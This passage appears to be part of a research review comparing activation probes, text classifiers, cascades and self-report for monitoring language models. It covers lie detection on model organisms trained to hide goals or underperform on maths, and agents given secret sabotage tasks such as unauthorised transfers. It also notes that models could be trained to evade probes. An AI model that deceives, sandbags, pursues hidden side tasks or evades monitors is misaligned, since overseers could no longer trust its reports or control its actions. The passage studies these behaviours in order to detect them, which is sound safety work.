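The normal model from the previous section gives an idea of the possible gain. In this example, the classifier has a separation of 2, the probe has a separation of 1, and their scores are uncorrelated. All catch rates are at a 1% false-positive rate for the whole system.

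| Harmless traffic forwarded | Caught if the classifier decides alone | Caught if a weighted sum decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 46% |
| 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 16% | 34% | 35% |

Forwarding half the traffic raises the catch rate slightly and halves the compute the classifier uses. If the system also uses the probe's score in the final decision, it catches almost as many harmful conversations as it would by running both monitors on all traffic. But a probe this weak can't forward much less than half without dropping too many harmful conversations. With a probe as strong as the classifier, the system could forward only 5% of traffic and still catch 56% of harmful conversations, but this assumes the two scores are uncorrelated, which is unlikely in practice when both are this good.

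The study attributes the improvement over the full classifier to partly uncorrelated errors. Any first stage with somewhat different errors could produce the same improvement, including a small text classifier, so the result doesn't show that activations add information.

Cunningham and colleagues also note that a cascade can do worse than its first stage alone. If the probe forwards very few prompts, the system treats all the others as equally harmless and loses the probe's ranking of them. They suggest adding the first stage's score to the second's, or having the first stage sort prompts into harmless, harmful and unsure. Later systems use both ideas. In any cascade, a low-compute first stage can become the weak point under deliberate attack, because the prompts it clears never reach the stronger classifier.

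### A probe or a second text classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* comes closest to isolating the value of a probe's score. Cunningham and colleagues used three monitors: a probe on the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, a small classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and an extra-small classifier about a third the size of the small one. They tested the monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons, and set each monitor's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

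On its own, the probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. This was better than the extra-small classifier and almost as good as the small one, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers then combined the monitors in pairs:

z = α · z₁ + (1 − α) · z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the two logits. The probe and the small classifier together had the lowest attack success rate and did much better than either alone. The two text classifiers together improved only modestly on the better of them. Since the extra-small classifier costs a third as much as the small one and the probe costs almost nothing, the text pair took about a third more compute and still did worse.

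This control is stricter than one that uses the same compute as the probe, and it shows that the probe is clearly the better use of compute. It is weaker evidence that activations contain something the text classifiers can't detect, because the extra-small classifier was also a worse monitor than the probe. A stronger second score usually helps more, even if its errors overlap equally with those of the first. Suppose a classifier has a separation of 2, and two candidates each have a correlation of 0.7 with it. In the normal model, adding the candidate with a separation of 1.6 raises the catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 37% to 38%, while adding one with a separation of 1.9 raises it to 42%. If the stronger candidate's correlation were 0.5 instead, the catch rate would rise to 47%.

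The probe's advantage could come from how well it performs alone, from making different errors than the other classifiers, or from both. To check for different errors, Cunningham and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the monitors' scores on the attacks. The correlation was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two text classifiers. But it could be different on harmless traffic, which is where false alarms occur.

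A 2024 workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, had already claimed that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, and suggested combining the two. A weaker claim is that a probe's errors correlate less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' errors do with each other. This fits better with Tillman and Mossing's finding that combining a prompted probe with the same model's answer was barely better than using either alone.

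Other differences between the monitors could explain the lower correlation. The probe reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations, while the text classifiers are built from other models, and classifiers built from different models can make different errors even if neither reads activations. The best control would be a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4. The researchers had one, which they used to produce soft labels (probabilities instead of yes or no) for training the probe. Combining it with the small classifier would take far more compute than using the probe, but it would show whether the benefit came from reading activations or from using Sonnet 4. The soft labels probably don't explain the result, since ordinary labels worked about as well.

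The researchers also chose α for each pair on the test set, which makes both combinations look slightly better than they would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the probe pair, where equal weights were close to the best. The small number of failures may matter more. Only 1.4% of the 7,000 attacks, or about 100, get past the probe, so the differences between the best systems may depend on a few dozen exchanges.

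### The same probe in a deployed cascade

When the researchers used the probe to select exchanges for the small classifier, the cascade stopped more attacks than the small classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The classifier uses almost all of a cascade's compute, which implies that the probe forwarded about 1% of the exchanges.

The production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more cautious. Its probe forwards about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score for these exchanges is

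z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

It replaced a cascade whose first stage was the extra-small text classifier, so we can use the cost formula to see where the saving came from. In the table, 100% is the cost of running the small classifier on all traffic.

| System | First stage | Forwarded | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on everything | None | 100% | 100% |
| Extra-small classifier first | 33% | 10% | 43% |
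| Probe first, if it also forwarded 10% | About 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Probe first, as built | About 0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The third row is hypothetical. Replacing the text classifier with a probe would by itself reduce compute about fourfold. Forwarding roughly half as much traffic brings the total reduction to nearly eightfold, which agrees with the reduction of about eight times that Cunningham and colleagues report.

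This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe forwarded. The earlier cascade flagged 0.036%, but the two systems guarded different models, so the difference is weak evidence about which has more false alarms. The comparison is good evidence that the newer system uses less compute, because the older one was also a working cascade rather than a compute-heavy classifier running on everything.

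### Forwarding only the uncertain cases

McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade to detect high-stakes conversations. Their probe scored every conversation, and the system sent the k% with scores closest to the median probe score to a language model. It averaged the two models' scores for those conversations and used the probe's score alone for the rest. They raised k from 10 to 100 and measured the mean AUROC over their six datasets.

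They chose the median because the probe's scores were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 didn't mark the cases the probe was least sure of. They also tried forwarding the cases with the highest or lowest probe scores, and using either the maximum of the two scores or the language model's score alone. Forwarding the cases near the median and averaging the two scores gave the most consistent results.

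Sending 40% of conversations to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was enough to match the performance of running that model on every conversation. For the language models that were better than the probe, a cascade typically gave the same AUROC as the model alone with a half to a third of the compute. The exception was the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, whose best performance no cascade improved on, though some came close with a fraction of the compute.

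The fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B did worse than the probe, but the two combined did better than either alone. Combining the probe with the prompted Gemma-3-1B, which had an AUROC of only 0.713, did worse than using the probe alone. A fitted weight might have prevented most of that loss.

The gain from adding the fine-tuned 1B model shows that the two monitors made partly different errors. Both were trained on the same synthetic labels, so extra labels don't explain the gain. But McKenzie and colleagues compared each combination only with its members, and didn't test a pair of text classifiers as a control. Running a 1B model alongside the 8B model takes only about an eighth more compute than running the 8B model alone. Without that control, the result may show only that combining two classifiers helps, whether or not one of them is a probe.

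Adding a weaker classifier can help in other settings too. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the strongest judge scores every answer, and only the answers on which it is uncertain are forwarded to weaker judges. For three types of hallucination, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the strongest judge alone. For a fourth type, the best setting did not use the weaker judges at all. The best share of answers to forward also differed between types, so an operator would need to tune it for each type.

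There are two reasons not to copy the median rule in a deployed monitor. First, the test sets were half high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two classes. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the median is an ordinary harmless conversation, and the cascade would use its budget to recheck clearly harmless cases. Second, the rule may do little for a strict threshold. With k at 40%, the top 30% of conversations keep their probe scores. These include the probe's worst false alarms, so rechecking the middle 40% can't lower the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues also advise against using this arrangement in deployment, where a high-stakes label would lead to further checks rather than be the final answer.

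### When more forwarding makes things worse

Kramár and colleagues applied two thresholds to a probe's score in their cascade for cyberattack prompts. The probe cleared prompts that scored below the lower threshold and flagged those that scored above the upper one. A prompted Gemini model classified the prompts in between, and its answer replaced the probe's.

To find the best pair of thresholds, they started by sending every prompt to Gemini. They then moved prompts to the probe from the two ends of its ranking, classifying the lowest-scoring ones as harmless and the highest-scoring ones as attacks. At each step, they chose the end that added the least error per Gemini call avoided. Sometimes the error fell, because the probe was right about prompts that Gemini got wrong.

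This explains the shape of their cost-error curve. Forwarding the most uncertain prompts to Gemini first lowers the error below that of the probe alone, because Gemini does better on these prompts. Past a certain point, the additional prompts are ones the probe already handles well, and Gemini's answer is more likely to replace a correct decision with a wrong one. The error then rises until it reaches that of Gemini alone. If the system combined the two scores with well-fitted weights instead of discarding the probe's, forwarding too many prompts should mainly waste compute.

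At its best setting, the combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone (2.04%), at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash a random fiftieth of prompts, instead of the ones the probe was uncertain about, would have given an expected error of about 2.63%, barely below the probe's 2.64%. Nearly all of the improvement over the probe therefore came from choosing the uncertain prompts. Combining the probe with Flash also worked better than combining it with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning.

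The exact size of the saving is less clear. Kramár and colleagues report the share of prompts forwarded at the best point as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. A fiftieth of the cost would mean 2% if every prompt cost the same, but their prompts ranged from a few words to about a million tokens, so the share of prompts forwarded can differ from the share of the cost. They also drew the curve by varying the thresholds and plotting test results, which makes its lowest point slightly optimistic. They argue that this isn't a serious problem because they varied only one parameter.

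Most of the confidence intervals overlapped, so there is only weak evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. There is stronger evidence that it is about as accurate and much cheaper to run. A paired test on the prompts where the two disagreed would show more clearly whether their accuracy differs.

The controls were the probe alone and each Gemini model alone. The researchers could also have replaced the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using its token probabilities to find uncertain prompts. This cascade would be a poor choice for deployment because Flash Lite costs far more than a probe, but it would help show whether the gain in accuracy requires activations. A small text classifier trained on the same labelled attacks as the probe would show how much of the gain came from the labels.

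### Giving a language model the probe's scores

In all these systems, a formula or a rule combines the two monitors. Another approach is to show the probe's scores to a language model and let it decide how to use them. In 2025, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, tested this on probes for deceptive answers. They compared a monitor that could see the probe's score for each token with one that could see only the text. They call the difference in performance the black-to-white boost:

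boost = performance with the probe's scores − performance without them

"Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts" reports weak but encouraging boosts from existing deception probes, where the boost is how much a text-based monitor improves when it is also given the probe's outputs. This is a more demanding test than the probe's own AUROC, because a probe that flags only lies that are obvious from the text could have an excellent AUROC and a boost of zero.

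A small boost is hard to interpret, though. The scores may contain little that the text doesn't, or the language model may be bad at using a long list of numbers. Fitting a weighted sum of the probe's overall score and the text-only monitor's score would help separate the two explanations. If the sum improves on the text-only monitor by much more than the boost, the language model is failing to use useful information.

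The control was the same monitor without the probe's scores, so even a large improvement could come from adding any second classifier. The experiment lacked a control in which the monitor saw token scores from a small text classifier trained on the same examples of deception as the probe.

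## When the text does not settle the label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it knows if she is a man or a woman, and it replies that it has no information. The reply is a lie if the chatbot has been assuming all along that she is a woman, and honest if it hasn't. Nobody can label this conversation just by reading it, though they could label a request for help with a cyberattack that way. Engels makes an exception for safety because of situations like this, where the model's own answer may be untrustworthy and its activations might help.

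Much recent work on this problem starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a linear probe on pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other to deceive, each followed by part of a factual statement. They reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. When they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

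Even the lower figure would be useful, but the models in these tests lied because of their prompts. A probe can do well on such data by detecting the instruction to lie, and a text-only monitor could do the same if it had access to the prompt.

### Labels that depend on belief

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a response that asserts at least one statement the model believes to be false. Whether the statement really is false doesn't matter. They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes:

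- The conversation contains the fact. For example, a software tool reports that a test failed, and the model tells the user it passed.
- The model gives a different answer when nothing pushes it to lie.
- The model's training required it to learn the fact.

Only the first kind lets a reader label the response from the conversation alone. The other two require knowledge of the particular model.

A model's training can be misleading evidence of whether it is lying. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or repeat it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way) and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A detector that does not flag their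 false statements as lies may therefore be correct.

Checking a model's beliefs also introduces a circularity. To show that a model believes something it denies, researchers must first detect the belief, so they can build test cases only from lies that are detectable in at least one setting.

Defining lies by belief alone leaves out the intention to mislead. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in a lie-detection contest, gives the example of a model that correctly says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will answer deceptively, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. This counts as a lie under the contest's definition, although it wouldn't fool anyone. Such examples make text-only monitors look more effective than they would be against a model that hides its intentions.

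### The same words from two models

The clearest test uses two models, A and B, that produce the same transcript x. It contains a lie if it comes from A but is honest if it comes from B. A text-only monitor that doesn't know which model wrote the transcript must give it the same score both times. If every transcript in the test set appears once as a lie and once as an honest answer, then

AUROC = P(the lie scores higher) + ½ · P(the scores are equal) = 0.5

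however capable the monitor is. A probe can do better because A and B have different weights, so they compute different activations for x. Their self-reports can differ for the same reason.

A probe could also pass this test by detecting which model the activations come from. The test therefore needs a second set of transcripts in which B is lying and A is honest.

The whole transcript has to match across labels, including the question. EleutherAI showed why by asking Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and keeping 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. The researchers paired all 120 with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," which is a lie only if the model knew the answer. Although only the questions differed, judges from three model families separated the lies from the honest replies better than chance,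 with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

The judges seem to have used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. Qwen3.5-9B's success or failure at answering a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. After the researchers accounted for the judge's knowledge, the remaining difference between the two groups was indistinguishable from chance. Judges also did no better than chance when the model denied knowing something about itself, where outside facts could not help. So a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 on denials of trivia knowledge may not be detecting anything that a text-only judge would miss.

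### What to compare a lie detector with

When labels depend on belief, each baseline tests a different explanation for the probe's success:

| Baseline | What it can draw on | What a probe shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest text-only judge | The transcript and the judge's own knowledge | Current models can't find the same lies by reading |
| The policy's self-report | The policy's own knowledge and context | The activations give a better score than the policy's answer |
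| Another model fine-tuned on the same labels | The transcript and the labels | The labels alone don't explain the lead |
| A copy of the policy fine-tuned on the same labels | The transcript, the labels and the policy's own knowledge | A probe makes better use of the labels |

If a deployed monitor could read the policy's written reasoning, the judge should be able to read it too. A test that withholds the reasoning may still be useful, because future models might not reveal their plans there, but it doesn't measure how well the judge would do with the access a deployed monitor would have.

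Self-report can be a good baseline even when the policy never admits to lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compute

s = log P(No) − log P(Yes)

The self-report score is the same kind of score as the logit difference for a prompted classifier. Suppose a deceptive model is asked whether it was truthful, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 99% after honest answers and 95% after lies. It always claims to be truthful, but its score separates the lies from the honest answers perfectly.

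When the transcripts are identical, a classifier fine-tuned from another model can't tell A's lie from B's honest answer, but a fine-tuned copy of the policy can because it starts from the weights that contain the belief.

### Removing the telltale text

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how much probes depend on words that reveal the behaviour. It scores a probe on full transcripts, including system prompts that ask for the behaviour and reasoning in which the model mentions it, then filters out those tokens and scores the probe again. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points across settings that covered sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias.

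According to the paper, researchers normally filter out these tokens when they evaluate text-only monitors. A comparison that filters them for the text-only monitor but not for the probe therefore favours the probe.

Filtering is harder for a probe than for a text-only monitor. If a researcher drops only the activations of the telltale tokens, later tokens can still carry information from them, because the model computed the later activations after processing the earlier tokens. Deleting the words and running the model again prevents this, but if the deleted words are the instruction to lie, it also removes the context that made the model lie.

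Model organisms can avoid this problem because their behaviour comes from training and needs no instruction. The paper's model organisms included some that never mentioned the behaviour in their outputs. On the organism for bias, probes had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test. On the one for sandbagging, the AUROC was 0.51, which is roughly chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test.

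*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) tests probes for malicious intent by removing the most predictive words. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, far below chance, because the probes gave most malicious prompts lower scores than harmless ones. Reversing the scores would have given an AUROC above 0.90, so something still distinguished the two groups, perhaps a side effect of the editing. But an operator using the original probe would have flagged the wrong prompts.

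### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each organism has one of seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing academic citations, underperforming on maths questions in English, or assuming that the user is a woman. It mentions the behaviour in its reasoning but denies it when a user asks.

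The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. They also tested some organisms on new tasks where the belief mattered. For example, they asked the gender organisms to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. Across these tasks, the organisms built on the older Qwen model behaved as intended in 60% of cases, and those built on the newer one in 78%.

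The study compares detectors on these organisms and on ordinary models given prompts that make them lie. One detector is the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Another, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to whether it lied. A third is a classifier trained on the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives medians.

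| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes still ranked many trained lies above honest answers, but the Goldowsky-Dill probe was almost useless at its threshold. The researchers had set the thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot answers, and these thresholds transferred badly.

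Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the probes in this study as ineffective. Cooney and colleagues conclude more mildly that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but could plausibly help an auditor who has other evidence.

GPT-5.5 Pro, which could read the organisms' reasoning, did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief, which favoured a judge that could read the reasoning. The result doesn't show how well GPT-5.5 Pro would do without the reasoning.

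The probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers used a prompt instead of training to make a model hide the user's gender, the Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training probably caused that probe's decline. The Goldowsky-Dill probe did badly even on the prompted version, so it may not generalise to this kind of lie.

### More data and larger probes

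Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether more training data and more powerful probes would help. Their FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, half of them with knowing falsehoods. They made most of the transcripts by taking a conversation from an existing dataset, adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and filling in a true or false reply. A reader can label these transcripts from the text alone or with the help of well-known facts, so the researchers didn't need to establish each model's beliefs. They could then test whether probes trained on these easier labels also detect lies that depend on a model's hidden beliefs.

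All their probes use activations from six layers. The simplest averages the scores of six linear probes. The EFC probe uses the mean and covariance of the activations across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. On the largest Qwen model in the study, these three have about 25,000, 3.2 million and 7.3 million parameters, respectively. A fourth design averages six small neural networks.

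Before scoring a response, the researchers usually add a question about it and supply each possible answer in turn:

score = probe(lying answer) − probe(truthful answer)

Subtracting the two removes any bias that the conversation adds to both scores. Like prompted probing, this takes more compute than an ordinary probe.

### Hidden goals and the model's own answer

The researchers tested the axial probe on seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own, bird-labs, which secretly steers customers towards a fictional cloud company. For each organism, they compared its denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. They removed the model's reasoning from the context before scoring.

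| Organism | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies caught by probe, 2% FPR | Lies caught by self-report, 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Too positive to Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Maths underperformance | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
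| Assumes user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Bird-labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |

The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for self-report. Each method did better on four organisms, and some of the differences were large, so a weighted sum of the two scores would be worth testing. But the probe had no overall advantage over self-report, which needs no training data. It didn't save compute either, since both methods run the model on the added question.

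Self-report may have worked because training taught the organisms to deny their goals but not to hide a lie when asked whether their last answer was truthful. A developer could train a model to hide the lie then too, and perhaps to evade the probe. Neither study trained its organisms to evade detection.

Bird-labs comes close to the test with identical words. One line in its system prompt says whether the customer is on an enterprise or a free plan, and the model has the hidden goal only for enterprise customers. The probe separated the model's lies to enterprise customers, in which it denied the goal, from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. The AUROC was 0.745 for the same kind of denial to free customers, and only 2% of those denials scored above the threshold. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't just react to the topic of the question.

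These results look much better than the AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.58 from the ICML study of textual evidence, but the probes, models and lies all differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies for which a monitor had found the hidden goal in the model's reasoning, though they removed that reasoning before scoring. The ICML study's model organisms never put the behaviour into words. A probe may do better on a lie that the model has just reasoned about explicitly.

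The comparison with the Did-You-Lie probe has a related problem. The axial probe's median AUROC on the seven shared organisms was 0.94, compared with 0.75 in the earlier study. But for this comparison the researchers left in the context the reasoning in which the model stated its hidden goal. They also used only the newer Qwen model and different questions. They estimate that probe design explains 0.09 of the 0.19 difference if they compare the axial probe with their best single-layer linear probe, and all of the difference if they compare it with their worst.

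The organism that underperforms at maths shows how hard it is to interpret a probe's failure. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe may be right, because the model might not believe it has the goal when the conversation contains no maths. When they added a maths question and the model's deliberately bad answer, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The example may have activated the belief, but it also put evidence of the behaviour into the text, so a text-only judge might have improved too.

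### Two tests with other kinds of belief

Hollinsworth and colleagues also elicited beliefs directly. They kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then gave it a hint that could change its answer. They tested whether the probe could detect when the new answer contradicted the model's original belief. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, both the axial probe and self-report were almost perfect, so this test can't show which is better.

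The probes did beat self-report on politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. For Qwen models of at least 9 billion parameters, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, while self-report reached at most 0.96. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers by reading them, so a text-only judge with the same knowledge could in principle find all the lies. The researchers were testing a case where only Chinese models were available as monitors. They also discarded the 81% to 92% of answers with intermediate scores, which made the test easier.

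### Agents with a secret task

The most practical experiment in *Telling FIBS* tests monitors on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In SHADE-Arena, one of the two benchmarks, half the agents also receive a secret instruction, such as to make an unauthorised bank transfer. The monitors score every step. A step is labelled positive if it comes at or after the first action towards the secret task.

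The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best text-only monitor. On BashArena, which has system-administration and programming tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the EFC probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps than a monitor using Kimi K3, a large open model.

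The text-only monitors didn't receive the agent's reasoning or the system prompt with the secret instruction. The agent had processed that instruction, so its activations could carry information about it. Detecting the instruction probably helps, but it isn't enough to do well, because steps before the first secret action count as negatives. An agent that develops a harmful goal by itself would have no such instruction in its context.

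Some commercial monitors did badly for reasons unrelated to their ability to recognise sabotage. On the largest Qwen model, Anthropic's safety filter blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on about half of the positive steps and 5% of the negative ones. The researchers counted a block as the highest possible suspicion score. Because 5% of negatives therefore had the top score, no threshold could catch any positives at a 1% false-positive rate, and the monitor's catch rate was recorded as zero.

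GPT-6.1 Sol had a similar problem because it often gave the maximum score of 100. On the same Qwen model, it caught none of the positive steps when the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, but 60% of them at a rate of 1.1%. The EFC probe caught 73% at 1%.

At a 5% limit, a commercial monitor beat the best probe on two of the three largest agents in SHADE-Arena:

| Agent | Best probe, 1% limit | Best probe, 5% limit | Best commercial monitor, 5% limit |
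|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 94% | 77% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 46% | 79% | 89% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 89% | 92% |

On Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol also narrowly beat the best probe at the 1% limit (65.1% vs. 64.5%).

The researchers set every monitor's threshold on the test data, so this doesn't necessarily favour the probes, but it doesn't show what false-positive rate an operator would get on new data. Reporting the best of four probes for each agent does favour the probes. The EFC probe was best on Qwen, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra it caught only 29%, while the average of linear probes caught 46%.

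On BashArena, the EFC probe beat Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and each agent's monitoring of itself, both in AUROC and at a 1% false-positive rate. Its AUROC lead was only 0.004 and may depend on the question added after each step. The researchers compared three questions on the same transcripts and chose "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" for BashArena. On the largest Qwen model, that question raised the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 over the one used for SHADE-Arena, far more than the probe's lead. The text-only monitors used the same prompts on both benchmarks.

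### The missing fine-tuned baseline

The text-only monitors in this comparison were all prompted rather than fine-tuned on the FIBS transcripts, so the probes had about 153,000 labelled training examples that the baselines lacked. The probes were still improving when the training set reached that size, which suggests that the labels contributed a lot to their performance.

The study therefore supports the claim that a probe can compete with a large prompted monitor while using a fraction of the compute. It doesn't establish that the advantage comes from reading activations, or that a probe is the best use of the labels. Researchers could test this on the agent transcripts by fine-tuning a text classifier on FIBS, giving it the same follow-up questions and comparing it with the probes on the same steps.

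For hidden goals, a fine-tuned copy of the policy would be a more informative baseline than a separate text classifier, which has no access to the policy's beliefs. Cooney and colleagues similarly suggest using reinforcement learning to train a model to confess when asked whether it lied.

### The contest of July 2026

EleutherAI's account of the Aletheia's Quest contest shows how much a stronger prompted baseline can change a comparison. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies from Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Detectors on one leaderboard could use the conversation, further questions to the model and a separate Qwen3.5-9B judge. Detectors on the other could also use the model's activations and token probabilities. The validation data came in two sets, Iris and Notus.

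| Detector | AUROC on Iris | AUROC on Notus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge supplied by the organisers | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Best supplied probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Supplied self-evaluation | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.513 |
| EleutherAI's rebuilt judge | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| Rebuilt judge with internal signals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

EleutherAI improved the judge by having it answer the question itself and break the reply into separate claims before deciding. The final system scored 0.187 higher than the supplied judge, but 0.168 of that gain came from the improved judge and only 0.019 from internal signals.

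Even the 0.019 gain provides little evidence about activations. The main internal signal was how much more likely the model was to answer "no" than "yes" when asked whether its reply was honest, which is a form of self-report. The system used an activation probe only when a conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check. The account includes no comparison with a second text-only score, which might have produced a similar gain.

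Self-report was less reliable here than in the FIBS study, and the supplied version did no better than chance on average. EleutherAI found that asking Qwen3.5-27B to judge its own conversations as if another model had written them worked very well, but this didn't transfer to Gemma or Nemotron. An operator should therefore try several wordings on the actual policy before concluding that self-report is a weak baseline.

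The probes were unreliable too. After the contest, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but ranked honest answers above lies on at least one other, by a statistically significant margin. Showing probe scores to a language model, as Parrack and colleagues did, might help if the model could learn when to ignore them.

Many of the contest's lies were simple factual errors, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. A judge can find these without knowing what the other model believes, so the contest provides less evidence about hidden goals. The scores may also be too high, because teams could submit repeatedly to the same leaderboard and the organisers had not yet announced results on the hidden test data.

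On the last day, a team called SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI on both leaderboards, with an AUROC of about 0.95 without internal signals and 0.97 with them. EleutherAI later learned that SAIN had combined extensive prompting with a LoRA fine-tuned model that needed only one pass.
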